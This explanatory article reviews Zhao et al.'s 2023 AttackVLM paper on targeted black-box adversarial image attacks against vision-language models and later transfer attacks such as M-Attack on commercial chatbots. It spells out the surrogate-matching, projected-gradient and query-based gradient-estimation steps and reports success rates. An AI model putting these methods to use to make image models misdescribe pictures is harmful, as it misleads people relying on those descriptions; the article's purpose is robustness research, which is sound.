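# Zhao et al. (2023) on the adversarial robustness of large vision-language models

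## What the paper tested and how it scored success

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph and ask what is in it. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers had known since the early 2010s that such images can fool image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, tested a harder case, in which an attacker who cannot look inside a vision-language model tries to alter a photograph so that the model describes something else that the attacker chose in advance.

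The seven authors worked at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, Sea AI Lab in Singapore, Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China. Yunqing Zhao did the work while interning at Sea AI Lab. They posted the first version on 26 May 2023 and presented the paper as a poster that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Later papers usually call the method AttackVLM, after the web address of the project page.

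Zhao and colleagues' conference slides date the open model BLIP-2 to January 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 to March, and the open models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 to April. GPT-4 could take images, but OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement described image input as "still a research preview and not publicly available", with a single partner trying it out. Zhao and colleagues attributed the delay to safety concerns, citing a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anyone could download the open models and build them into products, though in Zhao and colleagues' view nobody had thoroughly examined their worst-case behaviour. By the time of the conference, OpenAI was no longer withholding image input, since its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) had announced broad access on 25 September.

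### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA shows the usual construction in its simplest form. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined three parts:

- An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for similar content. LLaVA uses a grid of them, covering different patches of the picture.
- A connecting layer, here a single matrix, converts each of those lists into one of the length that the language model uses for words.
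- A language model, here the open chatbot Vicuna, receives the converted lists in sequence with the user's question and writes the answer.

Liu and colleagues never retrained the image encoder. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. MiniGPT-4 needed even less training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, took a pretrained image encoder and a module that condenses its output from BLIP-2, and used Vicuna unchanged. They froze all three and trained one connecting layer, which took about ten hours on four GPUs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still uses LLaVA to explain the design, with a small neural network in place of the matrix.

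The language model receives an image's embeddings, not its pixels. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that its embeddings roughly match those of a bird, Vicuna has little evidence that the photograph shows a dog. Developers also reuse a small number of public image encoders, often unchanged, so the attacker can probably obtain the victim model's encoder or a closely related one.

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a public pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 images and their texts. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own text, and lowered it for the more than one billion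 mismatched pairings in the batch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, a photograph of an otter and the words "a photo of an otter" get similar embeddings.

Zhao et al. (2023) use CLIP as one of their surrogate models, which are public models that the attacker can fully inspect and uses in place of the victim model. They also use CLIP's text encoders to score the attacks' success.

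### The attacker's knowledge, goal and means

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to those values, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one of them may change. Zhao and colleagues set ε = 8, which they describe as the most common setting in the field. Writing $x^{cle}$ for the clean image and $x^{adv}$ for the altered one, the rule is

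$$\max_i \left| x^{adv}_i - x^{cle}_i \right| \le 8$$

where *i* runs over all the values in the image. So a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the scale.

The rule limits how far each value can move, but not how many values can move. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them. Such small changes are powerful because there can be so many of them. Random changes of this size largely cancel out inside an encoder, but an attacker can choose them together so that they all push the embedding the same way.

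A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker, and robustness results mean little without one. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs along three axes.

An attacker may have white-box access to a model, which includes its architecture and weights, or as little as black-box access, which at most allows sending inputs and reading the answers. Zhao et al. chose black-box access. This restriction was self-imposed, because the victims were open models, picked so that others could repeat the experiments. They froze the weights and treated each model as if it sat behind a company's interface. They first altered an image using only a surrogate model, then refined it by sending many versions to the victim.

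An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Zhao and colleagues used targeted attacks throughout. In the paper's opening example, BLIP-2 correctly described a generated picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado. The target text was "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and when given the altered picture, BLIP-2 answered that it showed a pencil drawing of a sports car. An answer such as "a green cushion" would have been enough for an untargeted attack. Zhao and colleagues did not require the exact target text. They needed a graded score because a close paraphrase counts for a lot.

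The last axis is capability, meaning what the attacker may change. In this paper, the attacker may change only the image, within the budget of 8, and not the text prompt. This fits a case where the attacker supplies the image and someone else asks the question, such as when a visitor's AI assistant describes an image on a web page.

The paper calls this combination "the most realistic and challenging threat model". "Challenging" is fair, at least among the usual options, but "realistic" needs some qualification. Zhao et al. point out that they feed the altered file straight into the model, whereas a robot or a car would photograph the scene with its own camera, and they leave physical attacks to future work. A real attacker also might not always stay within a budget of 8, since invisibility matters only if a person is going to look at the picture. Otherwise, much cruder changes would work.

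Researchers had attacked models that caption images or answer questions about them before 2023. According to Zhao et al., most of these attacks targeted an older type of system, in which one neural network processed the image and a second, much smaller than today's language models, wrote the text. Most also made the attack easier by assuming white-box access or counting any error as a success, or else needed people to take part. The 2023 paper tested the harder combination of black-box and targeted attacks on models built around large language models, and used a score that a computer could calculate without human judges.

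### Images, target texts and victims

For the main test, Zhao et al. sampled photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of pictures sorted into a thousand categories. They assigned each photograph a random target text, usually a full sentence, from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. Random pairing is a sensible choice because the target normally has nothing to do with the photograph, so if the model's answer moves closer to the target, the photograph's own content is unlikely to be the reason.

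Every model that needs a question got the same one, "what is the content of this image?" The paper also shows freer, multi-turn conversations with MiniGPT-4, but these are hand-picked examples and don't count toward the averages.

There were six victim models. The last column of the table gives the score of each on unaltered photographs.

| Victim model | How it is built | Parameters | Score on unaltered images |
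|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | A single framework trained on noisy image–text pairs | 224 million | 0.450 |
| UniDiffuser | A diffusion model that can turn images into text and text into images | 1.4 billion | 0.402 |
| Img2Prompt | An add-on that turns the image into prompts for a language model | 1.7 billion | 0.461 |
| BLIP-2 | An image encoder and a language model with a trained module between them | 3.7 billion | 0.452 |
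| LLaVA | A CLIP image encoder, one matrix and Vicuna | 13.3 billion | 0.388 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's image components, one trained layer and Vicuna | 14.1 billion | 0.417 |

The six models vary widely in total size, but this is a limited guide to their vision components. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both use the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, so nearly all of their parameters are in the language model, and the vision component, which the perturbation acts on directly, is small. The models also differ in construction and in input size (BLIP and Img2Prompt take images of 384 by 384 pixels, the others 224 by 224), so any pattern across the table could come from several of these differences at once.

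### Reading the CLIP score

The score compares two texts: the victim's answer and the target. A CLIP text encoder, written *g*, turns each into an embedding, and the CLIP score is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \cos\big(g(\text{answer}),\ g(\text{target text})\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues calculated the score with five CLIP text encoders and averaged the results. An answer that repeated the target exactly would score 1.

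An answer unrelated to the target still scores well above 0. On unaltered photographs, with a random caption as the target, the average score ranges from 0.388 for LLaVA to 0.461 for Img2Prompt. These averages are the baselines, and only a rise above them can count as an effect of the attack. If a set of altered images scored 0.45, that would be a rise of about 0.06 for LLaVA but no rise for BLIP-2, which starts at 0.452. The score is an average similarity, so 0.45 doesn't mean that the attack worked on 45% of the images. One weakness of the score is that it has no threshold above which an answer counts as a success.

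The high floor in the scores comes from CLIP and has little to do with the victim models. *Mind the Gap* (2022) describes a "cone effect", in which the embeddings a network produces fall within a narrow cone, so any two of them point in roughly similar directions. The effect appears even in untrained networks with random weights. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured it on MS-COCO, the collection from which Zhao and colleagues drew their targets. The average similarity is around 0.3 between two images or two texts, but around zero between an image and a text, because images and texts occupy separate cones.

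The baselines in the 2023 paper are higher than 0.3, and the choice of encoder may be enough to explain the difference. With ViT-L/14, the largest of the five encoders, the six baselines range from 0.281 to 0.350, close to the later figure. With ViT-B/32, the same answers and targets give 0.437 to 0.515. Scores from different encoders therefore aren't comparable, and a later paper that reports a "CLIP score" from a single encoder may have a quite different baseline.

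Zhao and colleagues also use "CLIP score" for a second quantity. In a preliminary check on the surrogate models, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it means the similarity between an *image* and the target text. These scores are much lower. With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, unrelated photographs average 0.142, and pictures that an image generator made from the target text average only 0.313. A score of 0.3 is therefore a good match between an image and a text, but between two texts it would be lower than any of the six averaged baselines. The similarly named *CLIPScore* (2021), an established measure for image captions, multiplies the similarity between an image and a caption by 2.5, which would turn 0.313 into 0.78.

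## How the attack works and what it achieved on six open models

The attacker works first on a surrogate and then on the victim itself.

### Stage one: tuning the image on a surrogate

The obvious approach is to take a public pair of encoders such as CLIP and change the photograph until its embedding is as close as possible to that of the target text. Zhao and colleagues call this matching image-text features, or MF-it:

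$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; f(x^{adv})^\top g(c_{tar}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i \left| x^{adv}_i - x^{cle}_i \right| \le 8$$

Here *f* is the surrogate's image encoder, *g* is its text encoder and $c_{tar}$ is the target text. The attacker scales both embeddings to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine similarity. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget.

The alternative, matching image-image features or MF-ii, never compares an image with a text. The attacker gives the target text to an image generator, *h*, and then changes the photograph until its embedding matches that of the generated picture, within the same budget:

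$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; f(x^{adv})^\top f\big(h(c_{tar})\big)$$

In one example, the target was "a sea otter with a pearl earring". The generator produced an image of the otter, and the attack then moved the embedding of a cat picture towards that of the generated image. The attacker doesn't need access to the generator's internals, so a commercial service such as Midjourney would work. For the main test, Zhao and colleagues used the open generator Stable Diffusion. They used generated images so that the attacker could choose any sentence, including one for which no photograph exists. Results were comparable when they used the real MS-COCO photographs paired with the captions.

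The attacker solves either problem by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps while keeping it within the budget. Because the surrogate is public, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each value in the image would increase the similarity. Each step moves every value by 1 in the direction that increases similarity, then pulls back any value that is more than 8 from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 steps. A value can reach its limit after eight steps, but the remaining steps let it reverse direction as the rest of the image changes. The procedure took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per image on one GPU.

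The preliminary check on the surrogates measured the similarity between the altered image and the target text. With CLIP ViT-B/32, MF-ii reached 0.302, almost the same as the 0.313 of the generated pictures, while MF-it reached 0.570. On each of the other four surrogates, MF-ii was also within about 0.02 of the generated pictures, and MF-it was at least 0.2 above them.

MF-it looks much stronger on this check, but MF-ii had the higher average score on all six victims. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MF-it overfits. Its score of 0.570 is far above that of a picture that really shows the target, so the perturbation is probably exploiting quirks of one particular encoder that a victim with a different encoder won't share. They had also expected trouble with MF-it because earlier research found that such models can treat a sentence as a bag of words. Such an encoder may barely distinguish an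 astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut.

There may also be a geometric reason, since image and text embeddings occupy separate cones. To get from 0.3 to 0.570, MF-it presumably has to push the image's embedding towards the texts and out of the region where image embeddings normally lie. The victim's language model wasn't trained on embeddings outside that region. MF-ii targets the embedding of an actual picture, which is more likely to lie within it. This explanation is a guess, since the 2023 experiments didn't test it.

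The check on the surrogates is also biased towards MF-it, because it measures the quantity that MF-it maximises. MF-ii instead maximises the similarity between two images, and the paper gives no figures for that similarity.

### Stage two: learning from the victim's answers

A transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. An attacker who can query the victim can work on its answers directly, which Zhao and colleagues call matching text-text features, or MF-tt:

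$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; g\big(p(x^{adv}; c_{in})\big)^\top g(c_{tar})$$

Here *p* is the victim model, $c_{in}$ is the user's question and $p(x^{adv}; c_{in})$ is the answer. The budget is still 8.

The attacker can't compute this gradient, because that would require the victim's weights. But it is possible to estimate it. The attacker makes many copies of the current image, adds different random changes to each, asks the victim the same question about all of them, and checks which answers came closer to the target. The estimate, known as the random gradient-free (RGF) method, is

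$$\nabla \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ s(x^{adv} + \sigma\delta_n) - s(x^{adv}) \Big] \, \delta_n$$

where *s* is the similarity between the victim's answer and the target text, *N* is the number of copies, $\delta_n$ is a random direction (one random number for each value in the image) and σ sets the size of the random changes. Directions that improved the answer count positively, and directions that made it worse count negatively.

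For a toy example with invented scores, take an image with only two values, and suppose that the victim's current answer scores 0.50. The attacker tries two directions with σ = 8. One copy has its first value raised by 8 and its second lowered by 8, which is the direction (1, −1), and the answer scores 0.56. The other copy has both values raised by 8, the direction (1, 1), and the answer scores 0.48. The estimate is then

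$$\frac{1}{2 \times 8} \Big[ 0.06 \times (1, -1) \; - \; 0.02 \times (1, 1) \Big] = (0.0025, \; -0.005)$$

So the attacker should raise the first value and lower the second. As in stage one, the attacker uses only the signs, moving each value by 1, and then repeats the process from the new image.

Zhao and colleagues used 100 copies in each of 8 steps, or about 800 queries for one image and one target (808 if the unchanged image is queried once per step). The estimate is crude because 100 directions are very few for an image with 150,528 values. The formula becomes exact only with infinitely many copies and vanishingly small changes, but at σ = 8 typical random changes are as large as the whole budget. Many values in the copies therefore change by more than the budget allows, although the final image stays within it. Large changes are probably unavoidable because the victim model returns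 a sentence, and a tiny change to the image would often leave that sentence identical and teach the attacker nothing.

Stage two starts from the image that stage one produced, which already moves the model's output roughly toward the target text. The full attack, MF-ii + MF-tt, combines the two stages.

### Scores on the six victims

The table gives the averaged CLIP scores.

| Victim model | Unaltered image | MF-it | MF-ii | MF-ii + MF-tt |
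|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The full attack raised the score on every model, by 0.154 (LLaVA) to 0.396 (BLIP). Transfer alone, using MF-ii, added about 0.3 on BLIP and UniDiffuser and about 0.1 on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, but it barely changed the scores on Img2Prompt (0.461 to 0.476) and LLaVA (0.388 to 0.400). Adding queries raised those two scores to 0.791 and 0.542.

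Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that the transfer attacks alone can induce targeted responses "with a high success rate". That may be fair for BLIP and UniDiffuser, but it is hard to reconcile with the figures for LLaVA and Img2Prompt. An attacker who couldn't query those two models would have achieved almost nothing on average.

BLIP's high transfer score of 0.755 may not measure transfer between different models, because BLIP's own encoder may have been the surrogate. The abstract names BLIP as one of the surrogates and leaves it out of the list of models to which the images transfer. The caption of the main table describes the surrogates only as pretrained encoders "such as CLIP" and doesn't show which one was used for each victim model.

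The attack affected LLaVA least, although it was tuned on OpenAI's CLIP and should have suited LLaVA best. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) lists OpenAI's CLIP as the source of LLaVA's image encoder, whereas BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use one from EVA-CLIP, a separately trained relative. CLIP comes in several sizes, so the attack may have been tuned on a different version from LLaVA's. Another possible reason is that the attack matches one summary embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives a grid of patch embeddings. A perturbation could change the summary a lot and leave most of the grid readable. Zhao et al. don't examine either possibility.

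The results for BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 were closer to what was expected. The two models share their image components but have different language models, and the attacks affected them almost equally. MF-ii added 0.091 for BLIP-2 and 0.105 for MiniGPT-4, and the full attack added 0.186 and 0.197. This suggests that the image components determine much of the outcome, though it is only one pair of models.

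### How much weight the scores can bear

The averages in the main table are compatible with very different success rates. BLIP-2, for example, averaged 0.638 after the full attack, against a baseline of 0.452. If successful answers averaged 0.85 and failures stayed at the baseline, the attack would have worked on about 47% of the images. If successful answers averaged 0.75, it would have worked on about 62%. If every answer had drifted only slightly towards its target, the rate could be close to zero. Later work does report success rates. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), for example, reports 51.9% for its own attack on BLIP-2.

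Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, using 2,448 GPU-hours in all, but the table gives neither the spread between runs nor the number of photographs. This makes small differences especially hard to interpret. On LLaVA, for instance, MF-ii scores 0.003 higher than MF-it on average, but MF-it scores slightly higher with two of the five text encoders, so these results don't show that either method is better on that model.

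Stage two also optimizes the same kind of measure used to score it. MF-tt searches for images that raise the similarity between two CLIP text embeddings, so some of the gain could come from answers that suit CLIP's text encoder without being closer in meaning to the target text. Stage one doesn't have this problem, since neither of its versions uses the victim model's answers.

Scoring with five encoders partly addresses this problem. If MF-tt had only exploited the peculiarities of one encoder, the gain should shrink under the others. On LLaVA, stage two added between 0.119 and 0.156 depending on the encoder, so the gain is not specific to one of them. However, all five belong to the CLIP family and may share weaknesses, so human judges or a different kind of model would have been a more independent check. The attacker also can't write the answer directly. The victim's language model writes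 it, usually as an ordinary sentence, which leaves much less room for meaningless strings that score well.

The MF-it scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places under all five encoders: 0.492, 0.474, 0.520, 0.546 and 0.384. The two models have different input sizes, and their scores on unaltered photographs differ under every encoder. A copying error seems much more likely than a coincidence, but the paper doesn't explain the match. The full attack's results don't depend on these rows, but the comparison between MF-it and MF-ii partly does, because BLIP shows by far the largest gap between them (0.272). On the four models other than BLIP and BLIP-2, MF-ii leads by between 0.003 and 0.079. MF-ii probably does transfer better, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

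### What the victims actually wrote

The example outputs are the best reason to believe that the higher scores reflect a change in meaning, because readers can see without a text encoder that the answers roughly match the target instead of the original picture. BLIP-2 described one unaltered picture as a field with yellow flowers under a cloudy sky. The target was "A computer from the 90s in the style of vaporwave", and for the altered picture BLIP-2 wrote "A cartoon drawn on the side of an old computer". In another case, the description changed from a girl playing with bubbles to a stuffed white mushroom next to some leaves, where the target was a photograph of a mushroom growing from the earth.

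A successful attack can match the target only approximately. When the target was a sea otter with a pearl earring, the victim model produced "A painting of a sea otter wearing a colorful hoodie", which includes the otter but not the earring. Zhao and colleagues remark in their slides that MF-ii is limited by the targeted images, and a detail that the generator draws badly or the encoder barely represents is unlikely to appear in the answer.

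An error can carry over into later steps. Zhao and colleagues showed this with UniDiffuser, which can both describe images and generate them from text. They altered a pencil drawing of a sports car so that UniDiffuser described it as a hamburger with lettuce and cheese. UniDiffuser then generated a picture of a hamburger from that description. With MiniGPT-4, the false content persisted when the user asked follow-up questions, as one would expect, since the model still had the altered image and now its own wrong answer as well. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

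### Further tests

The remaining tests mostly use one victim each, and several consist of a few pictures.

Zhao and colleagues attacked UniDiffuser with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64. They measured the visible damage with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. In the example on their slides, LPIPS was 0.013 at a budget of 2, 0.054 at 8, 0.116 at 16 and 0.158 at 64. The answers came closer to the target as the budget grew, but this effect levelled off while the image kept getting worse. They take this as support for choosing a budget of 8.

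On UniDiffuser, Zhao et al. also tested different ways of dividing the budget of 8 between the two stages, from all transfer to all queries. A mixture beat either stage alone. This supports the two-stage design, although UniDiffuser is the model on which transfer already worked well and queries added least (0.043). Running the same test on LLaVA, where nearly all of the gain came after the queries began, would have told us more about what the transfer stage contributes.

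**Random noise.** Zhao and colleagues added random noise to finished adversarial images. One was a painting of three sunflowers, altered so that the model's answer described a red and black bird on a tree branch. With a little noise (a standard deviation of 0.025, or about 6 on the 0-to-255 scale if they used pixel values between 0 and 1), the answer became a bird sitting on a sunflower. With more noise, it went back to three sunflowers in a field. They call the images "reasonably insensitive" to noise, which is true of small amounts, but the test also shows that enough noise removes the effect. They saved their images as PNG files to avoid compression losses, so the main results don't show how well the attack would work on a website that recompresses uploads.

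The perturbation works only in combination with the photograph. To check whether it was a faint picture of the target, Zhao and colleagues looked at perturbations with the pixel values amplified tenfold and asked UniDiffuser to caption them. Neither the images nor the captions had any recognisable connection to the target text.

GradCAM produces heat maps of the parts of an image most relevant to a model's output. Zhao and colleagues applied it to Img2Prompt, using a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard and a version altered towards a black and white bird in snow. When they asked what the teddy bear was playing, GradCAM highlighted the skateboard in the original picture and irrelevant background in the altered one. When they used the target text as the question, the highlighted regions resembled those for the generated bird picture. This fits the idea that the altered image resembles the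 bird picture inside the model, but heat maps are weak evidence about mechanisms, and Zhao and colleagues warn that GradCAM has known limitations.

The paper acknowledges that the success rate is below 100%, and the slides show two altered images that the victim model still described correctly. Neither gives a count of such failures or analyzes what they have in common, so the paper leaves open whether some photographs or targets are harder to attack than others.

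## Later transfer attacks on commercial models

All six models attacked in the 2023 paper were open, so the results gave little indication of how the same images would affect a commercial model, whose image encoder might not resemble any public one.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested an attack on a commercial model in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (September 2023). They used public surrogate models to create altered images, then gave the images to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard described 22% of the images wrongly and refused to describe 5%. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong description counted as a success.

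### AttackVLM on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran the targeted test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, using 100 photographs, each paired with a target image. Their main perturbation budget was 16, twice that of the 2023 paper. To score an attack, they had the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

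AttackVLM succeeded on at most 2% of the images with each of three surrogates. M-Attack, the evaluators' own method, succeeded on 95% with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. Dong and colleagues' method, this time aimed at specific targets, succeeded on only 4% to 9%. At the 2023 paper's perturbation budget of 8, M-Attack succeeded on 82% with GPT-4o and 46% with Gemini, but only 5% with Claude, while AttackVLM stayed at 2% or below.

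The adversarial images made with the 2023 method did not transfer to commercial models. However, a different transfer attack worked on two of the three models within two years, so the broader concern still applied to commercial models.

### What M-Attack kept and what it changed

M-Attack keeps MF-ii's central idea of matching an image with an image rather than with text. It also keeps the fixed budget and the many small steps guided by a surrogate's gradient.

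One change is that M-Attack matches parts of the image. At each step it takes a random crop of the image under attack, enlarges it to full size, and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target image or a crop of it. The crops overlap but are never the same, so over many steps the target's content builds up in detail across the image. Li and colleagues chose this approach after examining failed attacks, where the perturbations were spread almost evenly and had no clear detail. Some failed attacks still made the model's answers vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". This happened in 45% of AttackVLM's failures on Gemini 2.0, compared with 6% on GPT-4o.

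Matching parts of an image may also help when the language model receives a grid of patch embeddings, as LLaVA's does, rather than just a summary of the whole image.

The other change is to use several surrogates at once and average their similarities. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one encoder adds little to the similarity under the others, so the attack favours perturbations that work on all of them.

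Li and colleagues tested cropping and the use of several surrogates by removing them. Without cropping, the altered image came closest to the target in the surrogates' embeddings but had the lowest success rate on the victim models. MF-it had shown the same pattern in 2023. Using a single surrogate reduced success by about 40%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also attributes weak transfer to overfitting, in this case to the surrogate's final layer.

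### Newer models

Three later attacks build on M-Attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2. Its lead author is Xiaohan Zhao, who also worked on M-Attack, not Yunqing Zhao of the 2023 paper. The team found that two heavily overlapping crops give almost unrelated gradients, so M-Attack's successive steps partly work against each other. M-Attack-V2 makes the steps more consistent by averaging over several crops before each one and adding a few images similar to the target.

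The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) concentrated the matching on detail that differs between neighbouring patches. It also damped the parts of the gradient that vary rapidly across the image, which Yuan, Mao and colleagues regard as mostly specific to one surrogate. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matched groups of similar patches. It also varied the brightness and colour balance during the attack, to make the result depend less on how a particular company prepares images.

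All four papers used a budget of 16 for the results below.

| Paper | Pairs | Success threshold | AttackVLM | The paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 0–2% | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 78%, Claude 3.5 29% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 (AttackVLM: 100) | 0.5 | 0–1% | GPT-5.2 46.9%, GPT-5.4 44.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4% |
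| Jia and colleagues, newest models | 1,000 | 0.5 | not run | GPT-5.6 Luna 55.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra 59.6%, Claude Opus 5 75.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |
| Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 0.3 | 0–5% | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, GPT-6 Luna 76%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%, Grok 4.7 98%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95% |

Jia and colleagues ran their newest tests in August 2026, and their five results average 66.7%. The last row has the most recent models. Google's models in the last three rows all belong to its faster, cheaper Flash line, so the table is weak evidence about its larger models.

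Newer models have not been consistently more robust. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-5, but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models, it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model that judged similarity also changed between these tests, but that alone seems unlikely to have moved the two companies' results in opposite directions. The companies keep their encoders secret, so outsiders can only guess at the reason.

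Rates based on 100 pairs are rough. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues report 76% for GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison but 58% in another table with the same nominal settings. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 61% for Luna and 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

Jia and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-5.4, with success rates of 81% on 100 pairs and 67.2% on 1,000. They chose some of the attack's settings by comparing success rates on 100 pairs across six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, which probably inflated the result on the smaller test. The five models in the table weren't among those six, so this tuning is less likely to have inflated their 66.7% average. The attack is a transfer attack in that the attacker never queries the victim while altering an image, but the researchers did use answers from commercial models to design it.

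The larger tests gave similar results despite using different sets of surrogates. Yuan and colleagues measured M-Attack-V2 at 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Jia and colleagues measured it at 38.3% and 63.0%.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether the attack works mainly when the photograph already resembles its target. On six commercial models, the average CLIP similarity between the two original images was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones. The difference is too small for initial similarity to explain much of the attack's success.

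### What counts as a success

The attack success rates in the table depend heavily on the threshold. Jia and colleagues print the judge's full instructions, which describe a score of 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.7 or above as matching in core meaning. A threshold of 0.3 can therefore count an attack as successful when the answer is only on a related theme.

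Yuan and colleagues scored the same answers at four thresholds:

| Threshold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Depending on the threshold, the attack on GPT-5.4 works on three-quarters of the images or on almost none. The 60% for GPT-6 Astra, measured at a threshold of 0.3, therefore isn't comparable with the 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, measured at 0.5. At the stricter 0.5 threshold, the figure for Astra would presumably be well below 60%.

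Li and colleagues also used a second measure that depends less on a judge's sense of similarity. People labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which keywords matched the attacked model's description. When GPT-4o was the attacked model, its descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of M-Attack's images, over half the keywords for 54%, and all of them for only 13%. With M-Attack-V2, the six newest models' descriptions matched every keyword for between 16% and 48% of the images.

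An attacker who only needs the model to report a child in an image that contains none will succeed far more often than one who needs it to report a child eating cake.

The main comparisons in these papers omit the success rate for unaltered photographs, a baseline that the 2023 paper did provide for its own score. This matters less when a weak attack scores close to zero, because the baseline can hardly be higher than that. It matters more for Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Yuan and colleagues also tested. Four older attacks, including AttackVLM, scored 54% to 68% on it at a threshold of 0.3 but failed almost completely on every other model. This looks more like a quirk in Gemma's descriptions than four successful attacks, and a baseline would have shown which it was.

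### Was AttackVLM given a fair test?

Li et al. and Xiaohan Zhao et al. ran AttackVLM with one surrogate model at a time and compared it with attacks that used several. All the comparisons covered only AttackVLM's transfer stage.

The number of surrogates matters a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues restricted their own attack to a single surrogate, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack fell to 2%, 1% and 2%, barely distinguishable from AttackVLM, so cropping alone added almost nothing on these models.

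M-Attack's improvement over AttackVLM seems to need both several surrogates and cropping. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack without cropping, which is close to MF-ii with several surrogates, failed on most images.

The later tests left out AttackVLM's query stage, so its low rates show that the first stage doesn't transfer to these commercial models, but not whether the full attack would work. In 2023 the query stage provided nearly all of the gain on LLaVA, so it might help on a commercial model too, even where transfer fails.

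Results for older methods also vary with the set-up. AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce the perturbations, scored 42% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test and 19% to 49% on the six newest models in Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues', but averaged 0.6% in Jia and colleagues'. The stricter threshold can't fully explain the gap, because Yuan and colleagues measured only 4% to 9% for AnyAttack even at 0.3. Results from a group rerunning a competitor's method therefore deserve some suspicion. AttackVLM's figures are more believable than most, since three papers report success rates of 0% to 5% on every commercial model in their main comparisons.

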